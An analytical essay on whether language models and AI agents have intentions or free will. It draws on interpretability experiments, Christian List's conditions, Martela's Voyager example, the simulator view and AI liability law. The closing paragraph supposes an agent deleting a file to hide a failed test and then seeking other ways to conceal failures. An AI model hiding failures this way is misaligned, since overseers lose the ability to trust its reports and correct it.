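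The repetition alone doesn't show this. A man who orders soup on 50 visits to a restaurant may decide on it each time only after he has sat down. Interfering with the answer gives a stronger sign. When the researchers started the model's answer with "Haggis is", its predictions of the next words were less certain than when the question had asked about haggis. We would expect this if the model had been about to discuss something else.

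The researchers also asked the model to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. As a model reads, it stores results for each word for later use. After the model had answered the open question about food in its own way, the researchers replaced its stored results for that question with those for a question about haggis. The model then reported that someone had started its answer for it. They could produce this mistake in all eight topics. In the opposite test, they began the answer with "Haggis is" and then replaced the stored results in the same way. Before the replacement, the probability that the model would report the interference was between 56% and 99% across the five topics tested. Afterward, it fell below 1% in four of them and to 16% in the other.

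Asvin G. and Lindsey take this as evidence that the model stores its intended topic and compares its answer with it. But the stored results presumably also contain the question. If the model now has a request to describe haggis and an answer about a different food, it can detect the mismatch without consulting any intention. This objection is weaker against Lindsey's earlier experiment, because he checked what the model could still read. The later experiment used simple prompts and mostly a single model, Llama-3.1-70B, which was well behind the best systems of 2026. Its results make it more likely that models settle on a topic in advance, but they don't show that models compare topics before settling on one.

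### List's conditions, one at a time

Christian List argues that people have free will because they have goals, options and control over what they do, and he thinks we should apply the same test to machines. In his view, a system has free will if we can best explain it as an agent that meets all three conditions. He argues that some AI systems could meet them, but he does not claim that every chatbot does.

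Intentional agency requires a system to act on representations of how things are and how they are to be. The "rabbit" features seem, to a small extent, to represent how things are to be. As evidence that language models also represent how things are, List cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that the models' representations of places and times stay much the same when a prompt is reworded.

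List gives the same answer to a common objection. A language model may give one user one opinion and the next user the opposite, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs or aims and only produces text that fits the prompt. Following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, List replies that accurate beliefs could be useful for predicting text, so a system trained only to predict might come to have them. Whether it does is largely a matter for experiment. This seems right about beliefs, but it doesn't solve the problem about aims. The same model can help one person write an argument for a new road while helping another write an argument against it. If the model itself intends both to get the road built and to stop it, it badly fails Bratman's requirement of consistency. We could avoid this by saying that each conversation has its own aims, or that the model intends only to help with each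 argument. Such intentions would be brief, but an intention only has to last long enough to guide the intended action.

List's next condition is having alternative possibilities. When we ask why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction, he points out, we assume that it could have stopped. He again argues that deterministic machinery need not rule out options at the level of agency. We can also sensibly ask why the model wrote "rabbit" and not "habit" in the couplet. It would have written towards "habit" if "rabbit" had been less active, so it had an alternative in the conditional sense. Language models also often pick their next word at random from the likely ones. This makes more than one continuation possible, but it doesn't show that the model chooses, just as random tumbling doesn't show that a bacterium chooses.

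The evidence is best for the condition of causal control. According to List, a mental state controls an action if the action would not have happened without that state, and would still have happened in similar circumstances with it. When he votes in a committee, for example, his arm goes up because he intends to vote yes. Lindsey and colleagues tested something close to this. When they removed the "rabbit" features, the model tended not to end the line on "rabbit", and when they planted a word, it usually ended on that word, even in other poems. This is control by an intention only if those features are part of one, which the test can't establish.

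List does not intend his conditions to cover every system that compares options. A chess computer examines its possible moves and picks the one with the highest score, but we can also describe it as a device that turns each position into the next. Because that simpler description works, he thinks we have no reason to ascribe free will to the computer. In his view, we do have a reason when a system is so complex that we cannot practically explain it without referring to goals and choices.

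List's view seems to make a machine's freedom depend on how well we understand it. If researchers could trace every step that leads a model to "rabbit", the model would apparently stop having options, although nothing in it had changed. List can reply that a good explanation in terms of goals is only evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is only evidence that someone can drive. But then a system that is merely hard to understand gives us weaker evidence than he suggests, since we may explain it by goals only because we have no better explanation.

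### An agent that plays Minecraft

People increasingly use language models as part of larger systems, called agents, which also have a memory, a way of planning and the means to act. Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, argued in 2025 that such agents already have what he calls functional free will. According to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he draws on Dennett and List, and his two examples are Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. Martela thinks that the only workable way to explain either is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He doesn't claim that they are conscious, or that their intentions interfere with the physical chain of causes.

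Voyager is a better example of intention than the rhyming model. An agent like this sets itself goals, divides them into steps and revises the steps when something goes wrong. Suppose that it sets out to mine iron, finds that it has no suitable pickaxe, and makes one first. It then does much of what Bratman expects of someone who intends to get iron. Part of its plan may be text that it has written and will read again. A shopping list is not itself an intention, since it could go unused, but a shopper who follows the list and crosses off an item when the shop has run out is settled on buying the rest. An agent that uses its notes in this way seems to be in a similar position.

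Spitenik adds less evidence because it is a fictional drone whose behavior Martela can stipulate. The example may show what we would say about such a machine, but not that one exists.

Voyager dates from 2023 and used GPT-4. In "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026), the research organisation METR estimated that GPT-4 could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half minutes. Its "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) put the figure for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. It is hard to see how an agent could complete tasks that long without keeping to a plan, so the case for intentions is stronger now than when Martela made it. But we can't tell from an agent's success at a long task whether it weighed one plan against another.

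Some philosophers doubt that a machine acts on its own if it does nothing until a person gives it a task. Sven Nyholm describes such machines as collaborating with the people who start and supervise them. Christian List replies that a hibernating animal is still an agent when it wakes up, and that a drone could watch a coastline for months and respond to threats nobody had specified in advance. People also intend many of the things they do only because someone asked them to, such as opening the door when someone knocks.

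### The actor and the part

A language model that writes "I intend to finish this today" may be like an actor playing Hamlet, who does not himself intend to avenge Hamlet's father. Asvin G. and Lindsey trace this view to a writer known as Janus and to Murray Shanahan. On this view, a language model is a simulator that can produce any of the characters in its training text. Further training picks out one of them, the helpful assistant, but the model still has no special connection with that character.

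Asvin G. and Lindsey argue that the further training changes this. It rewards only what the assistant says, often for how well it works and not for how closely it resembles existing text. To test whether a model treats its own words differently, they measured how spread out its predictions are. If *p* is the probability the model gives to each possible next word, the measure is the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

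*H* is 0 when the model gives one word all the probability, and about 0.69 when it splits the probability equally between two words. Five models each read answers to the same 20 questions, including answers they had written themselves. Every model predicted words more confidently when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such difference before it was trained as an assistant.

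Llama-3.1-70B was most confident as the ordinary assistant, but when the researchers told all five models to talk like a pirate or a scientist, each model was still more confident with its own text than with any other. This suggests that a trained model distinguishes its own writing from other text in whatever role it plays. But recognising one's writing is not the same as intending it, just as someone can recognise a song she used to hum without ever having meant to hum it. The researchers also don't know how the models recognise their own writing.

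The comparison with an actor also has a weakness, because Hamlet's plans have effects only within the play, while an agent playing an assistant who plans to send an email sends a real one. If the supposed character's plan selects the steps, survives interruptions and changes when a step fails, then something in the system functions as an intention. Being unsure whether to ascribe it to the model or to the character is different from finding no intention. The simulator view describes a chatbot that only writes a story about a man who plans to send an email well, because the chatbot has no such plan.

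### Does anything matter to it?

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, distinguishes functional autonomy from free will in a strong sense. A system has functional autonomy if it can pursue given goals flexibly without someone controlling it at each moment. To have strong free will, it must be able to revise its ultimate goals in the light of values. According to the critique, this requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt and pride, because nothing matters to a system without them. A delivery robot is no worse off if the parcel gets lost, and perhaps the same is true of a language model whose poem doesn't rhyme. Moral responsibility requires still more, including sensitivity to norms. By these criteria, today's AI systems have only functional autonomy.

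List replies to objections of this kind that consciousness is a separate matter. A being could in principle have goals, options and control without experiences, or experiences without control. The critique cites studies in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they supposed the robots were conscious. These studies are evidence of how people use the term, and they fairly challenge anyone who calls List's notion of free will the ordinary one. They don't show that a system without feelings can't be settled on a plan.

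Having something at stake isn't enough for intention either. A bacterium may starve if it swims the wrong way, but it doesn't intend to reach food. Having something at stake could still be necessary, because we might say that an agent to which nothing matters has no reason of its own to keep to one plan rather than another. A defender of machine intentions could answer that a goal which organises what the agent does is reason enough, and that requiring feeling as well begs the question. This disagreement is hard to settle because every being we are sure has intentions also has feelings.

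The requirement that an agent be able to revise its ultimate goals is more doubtful. If Aristotle was right that people deliberate only about means, humans don't meet it either. Many people do seem to change what they live for, but a person who never did could still intend to catch a train. Another objection in the critique, which follows Robert Kane, is that a goal supplied by a developer is not the system's own. But as with the robot that guards a sleeper, an agent may still have a goal that came from elsewhere.

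List's third condition requires an agent's intentions to make the difference to what it does. The critique is therefore also unfair in saying that he treats descriptions in terms of goals and beliefs as convenient summaries with no causal role.

It warns mainly of a practical risk, that a company could try to escape blame by claiming that its system acted freely and made the decision itself. List's own position gives the company little help, because he thinks responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. Martela goes further and says that responsibility may move from developers to the agents themselves. But developers can still be to blame for what a free system does. If a man trains his dog to attack and it bites a neighbour, he is to blame even if the dog could have done something else.

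Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders accepted in 2004, according to List, that artificial systems can be agents, and even moral agents, without necessarily having free will, mental states or responsibility. They reserve free will for beings with special internal states, which humans have and machines lack. Yet they also say that such systems could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and could have chosen differently. List thinks their view is close to his own if they drop the requirement of special states. But an intention is a mental state on most accounts, so if Floridi and Sanders are right, a machine without mental states can have alternatives, and in some sense choose between them, without intending what it does.

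### Liability without intention

The question matters in practice because legal liability often depends on what someone intended or knew. In the United States, a politician who sues a newspaper for defamation has to show that it knew its story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Suppose a chatbot accuses a senator of a crime it made up. The people who run the chatbot may not have known about the statement. If the chatbot has no state of mind either, then nobody knew or intended anything, and the senator may have no case despite suffering the same harm as from a false newspaper story.

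In their 2024 essay "The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions", the American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current AI programs don't have intentions as human beings do, but resemble agents who act on someone's behalf and create risks for others. The law already has standards that don't depend on anyone's actual state of mind, such as requiring reasonable care or presuming that people intend the foreseeable results of their actions. Ayres and Balkin want to apply such standards to AI programs, which in practice means applying them to the people and companies that design and use the programs.

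This proposal would make sense even if the programs did have intentions. Employers often have to pay for harm that their employees do at work, even though employees have intentions. A court could therefore ask whether a company took reasonable care with its chatbot without deciding what, if anything, the chatbot meant.

Whether AI agents act with intent matters to people trying to prevent accidents. Investigators of incidents in 2026 explained the conduct of AI agents partly by their motives. If an agent deleted a file because it mistook it for a duplicate, clearer file names might prevent a repeat. But an agent that deleted the file to hide a failed test may look for another way to hide the next failure, even if the file names are clear.
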